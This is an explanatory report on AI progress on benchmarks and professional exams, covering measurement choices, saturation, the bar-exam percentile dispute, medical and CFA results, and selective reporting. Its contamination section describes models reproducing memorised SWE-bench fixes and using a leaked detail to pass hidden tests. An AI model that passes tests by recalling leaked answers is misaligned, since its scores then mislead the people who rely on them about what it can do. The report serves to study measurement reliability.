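# Will AI Keep Improving Rapidly on Benchmarks and Professional Exams? The Trend Evidence

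## What the tests are and what continued progress would mean

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence mainly by testing AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or work through mathematical problems. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do three years earlier.

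A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Licensing bodies write professional exams, such as bar exams and medical licensing exams, for human candidates, who must reach a pass mark to practise. A model's exam score can therefore be compared with a human standard, but a benchmark allows this only if someone has also tested people on it. An exam covers a small part of what a professional needs, on the assumption that a person who can answer its questions can probably do the rest of the job. That assumption is based on long experience with people and may not hold for models.

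### How a model sits a test

GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, shows the procedure in its simplest form. An evaluator's program sends the model one question at a time, with a fixed instruction (the prompt) that might tell it to think step by step and finish with a letter. Another piece of code finds the letter in the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of questions the model got right, and random guessing earns about 25%. Coding benchmarks run automatic tests on the model's program instead of using an answer key. For essays and other open answers, a person or a second language model grades against a written rubric. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators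 who use a model as the grader to check a sample of its grades against human judgements.

Even this simple procedure involves choices. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, compares four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond and finds that each uses a different prompt. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting on one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

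Tools affect scores more. On longer tasks the model works inside a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, open files or search the web, and feeds the results back to it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. Two published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can therefore differ by more than the scores of two different models.

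Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six frontier models on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly, counting a task as solved if any submission was right. Compared with the first submission, this added 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the models were told after each try whether they had succeeded, and 9 when they were not. Few human exams give this feedback. Scores from repeated attempts are still useful, since a programmer who can run the tests also gets to try again,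 but the difference between them and a single-attempt score should not be counted as progress.

### Where the computation goes

Developers use computation on a model at three stages, and improving any of them can raise its scores. The first, pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge by teaching it to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

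In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The reward can come from human preferences, but it is easiest to provide and most dependable on a verifiable task, meaning one whose result a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as code that comes with tests or mathematics with a known answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes mathematics and programming as natural targets for reinforcement learning for this reason. Automatic checking also makes a task convenient for a benchmark. Developers can therefore train most intensively on the kind of task that is easiest for testers to grade, and scores on verifiable tasks may rise faster than ability at work that no program can grade.

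Inference, the use of a finished model, also takes computation. A reasoning model can use a great deal of it on one question, because it has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of working before it answers. An evaluator can put a given budget into one long attempt or divide it among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues measured the budget in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 points on FrontierMath, though the test used only twelve problems and results varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a far larger increase added almost nothing. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that a model's capability is a curve over the computation used, and that a score from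 a run that stopped while the curve was still rising is only a lower bound. A score can also rise without any new training because someone paid for more inference.

### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as requiring both that the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and that they are close to the highest the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, as when five models are all stuck near 40%, the paper calls it stagnation, which a better kind of model may end. Models can also reach human level on a test without saturating it. If people average 70%, the test can still rank a model scoring 80% above one scoring 75%.

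Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. They call this ratio R and define a saturation index of e^(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. For a benchmark with 400 questions, they use an effective size of 20, the square root, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the uncertainty is about 9.5 points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which they class as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 72% instead, the index would be 0.05. The index has an obvious weakness, which they acknowledge. It is based on the best score so far rather than the true ceiling, so five models bunched at 40% also look saturated.

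Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can inflate a score because the model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The size of this effect is hard to measure in existing models because their training data are mostly secret, so Singh (2026) ran an experiment in *LeakScale*. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four plausible values to choose from and nothing to reveal the correct one. For each kind of task, Singh trained two versions of a model, showed each version the answers to a different half, and compared results on the same tasks with and without exposure.

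Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Exposure added between 3 and 11 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the effect, and restructuring them still left a gain of 3 to 6 points, so test writers cannot rely on paraphrasing to remove the effect of a leak. These figures cannot be used to correct scores on real benchmarks, because Singh's training data repeated each answer many times and the tasks could not be solved by reasoning. A leaked question that a model could have solved anyway adds nothing to its score. The effect on trends depends mostly on whether exposure grows. A leak that raises every model's score equally lifts the trend line without making it steeper, but a public benchmark that people discuss online for years may well give later models more help than earlier ones.

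### Three readings of the question

The question "Will AI keep improving rapidly on benchmarks and exams?" can be about current tests, future tests, or the ability both are meant to measure.

Rapid improvement on any given test has to stop eventually, because no score can pass 100%. The real ceiling is often a little lower, since some answer keys contain mistakes. A model that scores 92% can gain at most eight more points. When scores stop rising for this reason, that isn't evidence that the models have stopped improving. It is still unclear whether scores on new, harder tests will rise as fast as they did on the old ones, and whether the underlying ability will keep growing at its present rate. Most people who ask about continued progress seem to want to know about the underlying ability.

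A small example shows how badly raw scores can answer it. Let a model's ability and a test's difficulty be numbers on the same scale, and let the chance of success on each question be

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. In this example, the best model's ability rises by one unit a year. Test A's difficulty is two units above the starting ability, and test B is four units harder than test A.

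| Year | Ability minus difficulty of A | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 50% |

The same steady improvement can look like a slowdown on one test and a breakthrough on another. Scores on test A rise by 15, 23, 23 and 15 points, then 7, then 3, so someone who watches only that test would think progress had taken off and then nearly stopped. On test B, scores barely change for three years and then jump.

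*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with one addition, a slope for each benchmark that reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep. If the slope multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by three, for instance, the score on test A rises from 5% to 95% between year 1 and year 3, again with ability rising one unit a year. A sudden jump on a single benchmark may therefore be due as much to the choice of questions as to the models.

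The formula can also be run backwards to estimate ability from a score, which works well in the middle of the range and poorly at the ends. On a 198-question test, going from 99 correct answers to 101 is a gain of 0.04 units, or about two weeks of progress at the example's rate. Going from 194 to 196 is a gain of 0.7 units, or more than eight months of progress, but two lucky guesses or two errors in the answer key could produce it. A nearly saturated test therefore gives very little information about whether progress is continuing.

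How quickly models do well on a new test also depends on how hard its authors make it. If ability grows by one unit a year, models will take two years to reach 50% on a test pitched two units above the current best model, and four years on one pitched four units above. Benchmarks could therefore start to last longer only because authors wrote harder ones, or less long because authors in a hurry wrote easier ones, even if models kept improving at the same rate.

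Ability has no natural unit. Ho and colleagues point out that their formula fits the data equally well if they stretch or shift the whole scale, so they have to choose its zero and its unit. They also treat ability as a single number, a simplification they concede is false, since a model can improve at programming while hardly improving at something else. "The same rate" therefore means the same rate on a particular scale. A quantity that doubles every year grows steadily on a logarithmic scale and ever faster on an ordinary one, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether progress is speeding up.

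Different kinds of evidence bear on these readings. Exam results and benchmark histories record how particular scores rose and how long each test stayed useful. Indices that combine many benchmarks estimate underlying ability through item response theory, a statistical method that places test-takers and questions on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses task length instead of a score. It estimates how long a task an AI can complete with a given chance of success, measuring length by the time human experts take. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate performance to model size, data or computation. They can indicate how much a larger training run would improve performance, provided the formula holds beyond the range it was fitted to. Records of pretraining loss (a model's average error in predicting text) can show whether that stage of training is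 still yielding gains. None of these can establish that the causes of progress will last, which depends on the supply of chips, power, data and money, and on how much AI now contributes to its own development. Studies of real work can test whether higher scores bring more useful output, and comparing old forecasts with what happened gives some idea of how far to trust extrapolations.

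## Results on professional exams

The bar exam is the most famous professional exam that AI has gone from failing to passing. Many US states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam, which is scored out of 400, with half the points from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. Each state sets its own pass mark. The most common is 270, and Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* gives Arizona's 273 as the highest.

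In late 2022, the law professor Daniel Martin Katz and his colleague Michael Bommarito gave the bar exam to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. It could not pass any part, according to Above the Law's *New GPT-4 Passes All Sections Of The Uniform Bar Exam* (2023). Katz thought a language model might well pass the multiple-choice half within 18 months, according to Chicago-Kent's *Just the Beginning*, and one did in about three. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Katz, Bommarito and two co-authors reported that it had passed every part with a total score of 297 (OpenAI's figure was 298). JD Supra's *Study on Impressive UBE Score by GPT-4* puts GPT-4's scaled score on the multiple-choice half at 158, up from 116 for GPT-3.5. People who sat that half in July 2026 averaged 140.7, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026).

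### The "90th percentile"

OpenAI also announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out which group of test-takers OpenAI had used for comparison. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The figure fits a chart from Illinois for February 2019, on which a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February are trying again after failing in July, and they score much lower. The median on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. On the July chart, GPT-4 is at about the 68th percentile.

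Even in July, roughly 23% of candidates are repeaters, so Martínez next estimated how first-time candidates score. Their mean on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. The examiners scale the essays to match, which makes the mean total about 287.6. To get the spread, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and used New York's pass rate. If a known share of candidates falls below a known pass mark, the standard deviation is

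σ = (pass mark − mean) / z,

where z is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of candidates below it. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations, and that is the 62nd percentile.

Practising lawyers have all passed, so the last step removes everyone who failed. About 62% of first-timers score below 298 and about 31% score below 270. Of every 100 first-timers, then, 69 pass, and GPT-4 beats 31 of those 69, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract says 48%, but the paper's own table has 45%.)

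| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's percentile drops most on the essays, which Martínez considers the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's daily work. The essay score behind these percentiles, 140 out of 200, is also open to doubt. Katz and colleagues graded GPT-4's essays against sample good answers from Maryland, whose scores only the examining board knows. They had no official rubric and no training as bar graders, and they did not grade blind at first, although independent lawyers who later graded blinded samples gave equal or higher marks. If the essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall to the 24th percentile of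 first-time test-takers on the essays.

Martínez's critique leaves GPT-4's pass intact. Martínez ran GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions 50 times, and it averaged 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original 75.7%. GPT-4 would have failed at the usual pass mark of 270 only if its essays deserved less than 112, a score that about 96% of first-timers beat. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's lower percentile. The dispute matters less for the trend, because changing the comparison group shifts both models' percentiles. Against first-timers, GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd, which is still a huge jump between two consecutive models.

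### Law since GPT-4

In June 2026, LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam* still listed only GPT-4's result for the full exam, which suggests that developers lost interest once a model had passed. The more recent evidence comes from other countries and from law schools.

To pass Taiwan's bar exam, a candidate must finish in the top third and score more than 400 points, or roughly 350 on the legal subjects alone. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that five models reached the threshold when language models graded their answers, and that three of them (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B) came close to the average admitted candidate's score.

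Professors at the University of Maryland have repeatedly given models their own final exams, grading the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned grades between B+ and D. Three semesters later, in spring 2025, the reasoning model o3 got three A+s, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 got two A+s, a B+ and five other grades in the A range, no better than o3 and arguably a little worse. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) quotes the professors as saying that this may be part of a wider plateau on legal tests, but may also be noise in a small sample. The A+ cap on grades can't fully explain the lack of improvement, since six of GPT-5.5's eight grades were below A+.

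The top scores on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, are also close together. On 1 October 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) scored 88.6%, 88.5% and 88.3%. Whether the benchmark is saturated or progress has stalled depends on how many of the remaining 11% or so of questions can be answered correctly at all, which the leaderboard doesn't show.

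Long written exams in other legal systems stayed hard for much longer. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts gave the models' essays an average of 25.6 out of 100, and no essay earned the top grade. o3, which had earned A+s in Maryland, scored about 30. The study did not include the newest models, which now do well on at least one comparable test. On *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of full written opinions from German public-law exams, Claude Opus 5 scores 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 67.1. The next model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores 43.8. An expert's answer to the wrong case scores zero, so fluent legal prose alone earns no points. The Japanese and German scores use different scales, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress, but it does suggest that written legal analysis is no longer out of reach.

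The gap between the leaders and the rest also appears in Thai law. On the bar-standard score in *NitiBench+* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 reaches 7.78 when it can search the statutes and 7.40 from memory. No model with downloadable weights scores above 3.92 from memory. An "AI" result on a law exam can therefore mean very different things depending on which model took the exam.

### Medical licensing questions

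The record on medical exams is longer and cleaner, because researchers have used the same set of questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination for years. The pass mark is about 60%, and the usual figure for human experts is 87%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that the best specially trained model of 2022 scored 50.3%, while OpenAI's Codex just passed that year with 60.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.1% in 2023. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen current models in September 2026, and Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the top score of 94.7%. They did not test Anthropic's models or Google's Gemini, so the true best score may be higher.

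The share of wrong answers fell by 65% in the year between Codex and GPT-4, and by another 62% in the three years between GPT-4 and the 2026 leaders. Progress was slower per year in the second period but still substantial. The slowdown looks sharper in raw scores, which rose by 26 points in the first period and by fewer than 9 in the second.

Results on the exam's three stages, called Steps, are just as high. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports 93.3%, 97.5% and 94.9% for GPT-5. The older GPT-4o had already scored above 91% on each Step, so the exam hardly distinguishes the two models. Models have more room to improve on Indian medical entrance questions, where the best score rose from 73.7% in 2023 to 83.8% in 2026, still below the experts' 90%. For specialty boards, *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (2025) cites earlier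 results of 55.8% for GPT-3.5 and 75.8% for GPT-4 on questions from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's course. They show an early jump similar to the one on the general exam.

Licensing questions still measure one kind of progress, the shrinking size of models that can pass. Qwen 3.5 9B, which a hospital could run on its own hardware, scored 91.9% on the US questions, well above GPT-4's 2023 score.

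### The CFA exams

Investment professionals qualify as Chartered Financial Analysts by passing three exams. Level I has standalone multiple-choice questions, Level II has multiple-choice questions about case descriptions, and Level III adds written answers. The CFA Institute does not disclose the percentage needed to pass, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) notes, so researchers use estimates.

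*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested old and new models on the same 980 mock questions, which makes its results easier to compare than most. It set the pass mark at 70% for Level I and 60% for Level II, with a minimum score in every topic. For Level III, the pass mark was an average of 63% across the two parts. The scores below come from runs in which the models were told to reason step by step.

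| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

GPT-3.5 failed all three levels of the CFA exams. GPT-4 averaged 62.0% on Level III, one point short of passing. All six of the newer models that Patel and colleagues tested in 2025 passed all three levels. Ethics remained a weakness. On Level II, Gemini 3.0 Pro got 5 of 24 ethics questions wrong, compared with 9 of the other 152.

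The written scores need more caution than the rest. Another language model, o4-mini, graded them, and such graders tend to reward long answers. A few months earlier, *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) had reported 61.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Level III essays, while Patel and colleagues reported 82.8% for a model of the same name. The two studies used different mock exams, prompts and grading, and with a 21-point gap between their results, essay scores from separate studies can't support a trend line.

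### Why a pass says less about a model

A licensing exam only has to separate candidates who pass from those who fail, so its writers have no reason to include many questions that only the very best could answer. Candidates also have no reason to score far above the pass mark, and Martínez notes that a bar candidate gains nothing professionally from exceeding 270. Once models score well above the pass mark, most questions therefore no longer distinguish between them. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that twelve models, some of them quite weak, all got the same 47% of questions right across four medical question sets and all got another 3.5% wrong, so only about half the questions distinguished between any of the models.

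The multiple-choice format also raises models' scores. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices and asked for open answers, mean accuracy on three of the sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least 24 points, and the two built specially for medicine lost the most. People also find open questions harder, so some drop was to be expected, but doctors don't get a list of four possible diagnoses to choose from. Memory of published questions seems to explain less of the high scores, since accuracy held up fairly well on questions that the models could not reconstruct from the choices.

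A more basic problem is the assumption that anyone who passes an exam can also do the rest of the job. This is reasonable for doctors, who have usually spent years with patients by the time they can pass, and have learned how to question them and when to worry. A language model learned from text, so it may not have those skills. Martínez similarly argues that the bar exam covers general rules rather than the law of any particular state, and that answering multiple-choice questions is not part of a lawyer's work.

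*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that exam questions don't test the skill of gathering information from a patient. They present the relevant facts already selected and ordered, while a real patient offers a vague complaint and the doctor must draw out the rest. The paper calls this difference the preformulation gap and cites a classic study to show how much diagnosis depends on gathering information. In 66 of 80 new outpatients, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that models might be weak at this because pretraining gives them little practice in noticing what is absent from a text.

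Exam success may also depend on how much people have written about a subject. On the US licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators, an open model with 31 billion parameters scored 51.9% before any special training. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to reactor documents being scarcer on the web than medical and legal text. The model was also much smaller than a frontier system, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall came from its size and how much from the scarcity of documents.

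### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, directly tested the link between exam knowledge and practical use. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

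Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose correctly about as often as the people who used the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

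In 16 of 30 sampled transcripts, the user first gave an incomplete account of the symptoms, and added more later in only 7 of those. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 66% to 73% of the time, well below their performance with the full text. Users then often left the right suggestion out of their final answer. The models made it harder to pick out by offering an average of 2.2 possible conditions, only about a third of which were correct.

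Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same ten conditions. The models usually beat the 60% pass mark, but their scores were almost unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

Users are partly responsible for that failure, but doctors see the same kind of patient and get around the problem by asking questions. The more serious limitation is that all three models date from 2024 or earlier and none was a reasoning model. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do any better.

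### Gains on realistic cases

Newer tests that imitate professional work show models improving, sometimes where exam-style scores have levelled off. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how well models sort reports of patient safety incidents under a written policy. GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5 score almost the same on the final verdict, at 97.0% and 97.8%, but on escalating ambiguous cases GPT-5 scores 7.8 and GPT-5.5 scores 66.5. A test that recorded only verdicts would have shown almost none of this improvement. The medically specialised models scored near the bottom, though such models do respectably on licensing questions.

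An unrealistic test format can also make models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a report that chatbots underrate medical emergencies. Five models from late 2025 and early 2026 averaged 63.6% when they had to choose from fixed options under exam-like instructions, and 70.1% when they received natural messages and could answer freely.

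In law, *PLawBench* (2026) scores consultations, case analyses and legal documents against detailed rubrics. GPT-5 earned 67.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 66.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.1%, so the leading models of 2025 were competent at such work but far from a perfect score. AI did better in a direct comparison with experts, in which sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law and then judged answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*).

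These results make it hard to argue that models have learned only to pass exams. They do not yet resolve the concern Bean and colleagues raised, because the professors' questions were already written and researchers wrote the natural-sounding patient messages. A trial of late-2026 models with real users, on the same ten scenarios, would show whether people who ask the models for help benefit from the gains.

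## How quickly benchmarks have been solved

For several years the standard benchmark for language models was MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. When MMLU came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

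The table compares MMLU with seven other well-known tests, three of them from the ARC-AGI series. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker works out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions. "Near saturation" means that the best score had reached about 90%, or about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tasks lower the highest achievable score. Most of the latest scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model launched in September 2026, and *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI. The human scores for the first two ARC-AGI tests come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A dash means the test has no standard human score.

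| Benchmark | Launched | Best AI score at launch | Human reference | Near saturation | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | near 0% | 97% and 98% (two testers) | late 2025, after 6 years | 98.5% (November 2026) |
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% | about 90% (estimate for experts) | 2024, after 4 years | 90.2% (2025) |
| GPQA-Diamond | November 2023 | about 39% | about 70% (experts with PhDs) | late 2025, after 2 years | 96.0% (September 2026) |
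| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | about 33% | – | by February 2026, after 18 months | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | – | mid-2026, after less than 2 years | 97.6% on the hardest tier (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | early 2025 | 13.4% | – | not yet | 65.0% with tools (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | at least two people solved every task | mid-2026, after 15 months | 95.8% (November 2026) |
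| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | people can solve every game | September 2026, after 6 months | 100% (November 2026) |

### Are tests falling faster?

The ARC-AGI series shows the sharpest acceleration. The first test lasted about six years, the second about fifteen months and the third six months. Humanity's Last Exam is a counterexample. It came out shortly before ARC-AGI-2, but the best model in OpenAI's September table still got about a third of it wrong.

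A list of solved tests will also show shorter lifetimes for newer tests, even if models are not solving tests any faster. Any benchmark released in early 2025 and already solved must have lasted less than two years, because two years have not yet passed. The 2025 tests that take longer to solve are not on the list yet. A fair comparison has to include unsolved tests, or measure the share of each year's new tests that models solved within, say, eighteen months.

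ARC-AGI-1, GPQA-Diamond, FrontierMath and all the later ARC-AGI tests approached saturation between late 2025 and September 2026, although their launch dates span more than six years. This looks more like a period of rapid improvement on many tests at once than a steady decline in the time needed to solve each new test. It is still strong evidence of rapid progress, since these tests cover quite different skills.

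ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, under which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Sol had used the standard scaffold. Even with the standard scaffold for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

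ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public to see how many moves people need. With the more generous scaffold, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep an advantage here because it thought a model might need far more trial and error to solve a game.

### Leaked answers

Researchers can find out how much contamination inflates scores by writing new questions that match an old test and comparing the results. In 2024 a team at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new test, GSM1k, than on the original, while the scores of the leading models of the time hardly dropped.

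Contamination can be worse on tests built from public material. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real bugs in open-source software, and the original fixes are on the web. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to probe three other models for memorized material on every task, over up to fifteen turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

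A model can benefit from such memories without reciting them. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, and the model added it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. If memory accounts for all 31, it added about 6 points to the model's score on the 500 tasks, while the best score had risen by nearly 50 points since launch. Memory probably also helped on some ordinary tasks, so its total effect may be larger than 6 points, but it would have to be several times larger to explain most of the rise.

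ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Because older flaws may appear in training data, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra, the newer model, scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The lower scores on the new version might mean that leaked answers had helped a great deal on the original, or that the new tasks were harder. But Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 points to 33.5 on the new version, and we would expect it to shrink if Astra's progress were mostly memorization.

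A model also can't recall an answer that nobody has found. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 246, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that number to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can improve its published results by running a test many times, or testing many versions of a model, and reporting the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Meta privately tested 27 versions there before it launched Llama 4.

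If 27 versions of a model are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. On GPQA-Diamond, where one standard error is 2 to 3 points, choosing the highest score would add 4 to 6 points without any improvement in the model.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI revised its published figures around Astra's launch. OpenAI first gave Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The score it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. That tier has only 41 private problems, so the ten-point fall amounts to four problems. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates, and some of the changes favoured Anthropic. Forlini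 also reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that Meta had "fudged" Llama 4's results, which the company had earlier denied.

Test settings can matter more than which run a developer picks. A reader complains in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI once reported 32% on FrontierMath where Epoch AI measured 11%. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores on that benchmark rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold and token limits in its own runs in February 2026. A trend line combining the old and new results would include gains that came from the new settings.

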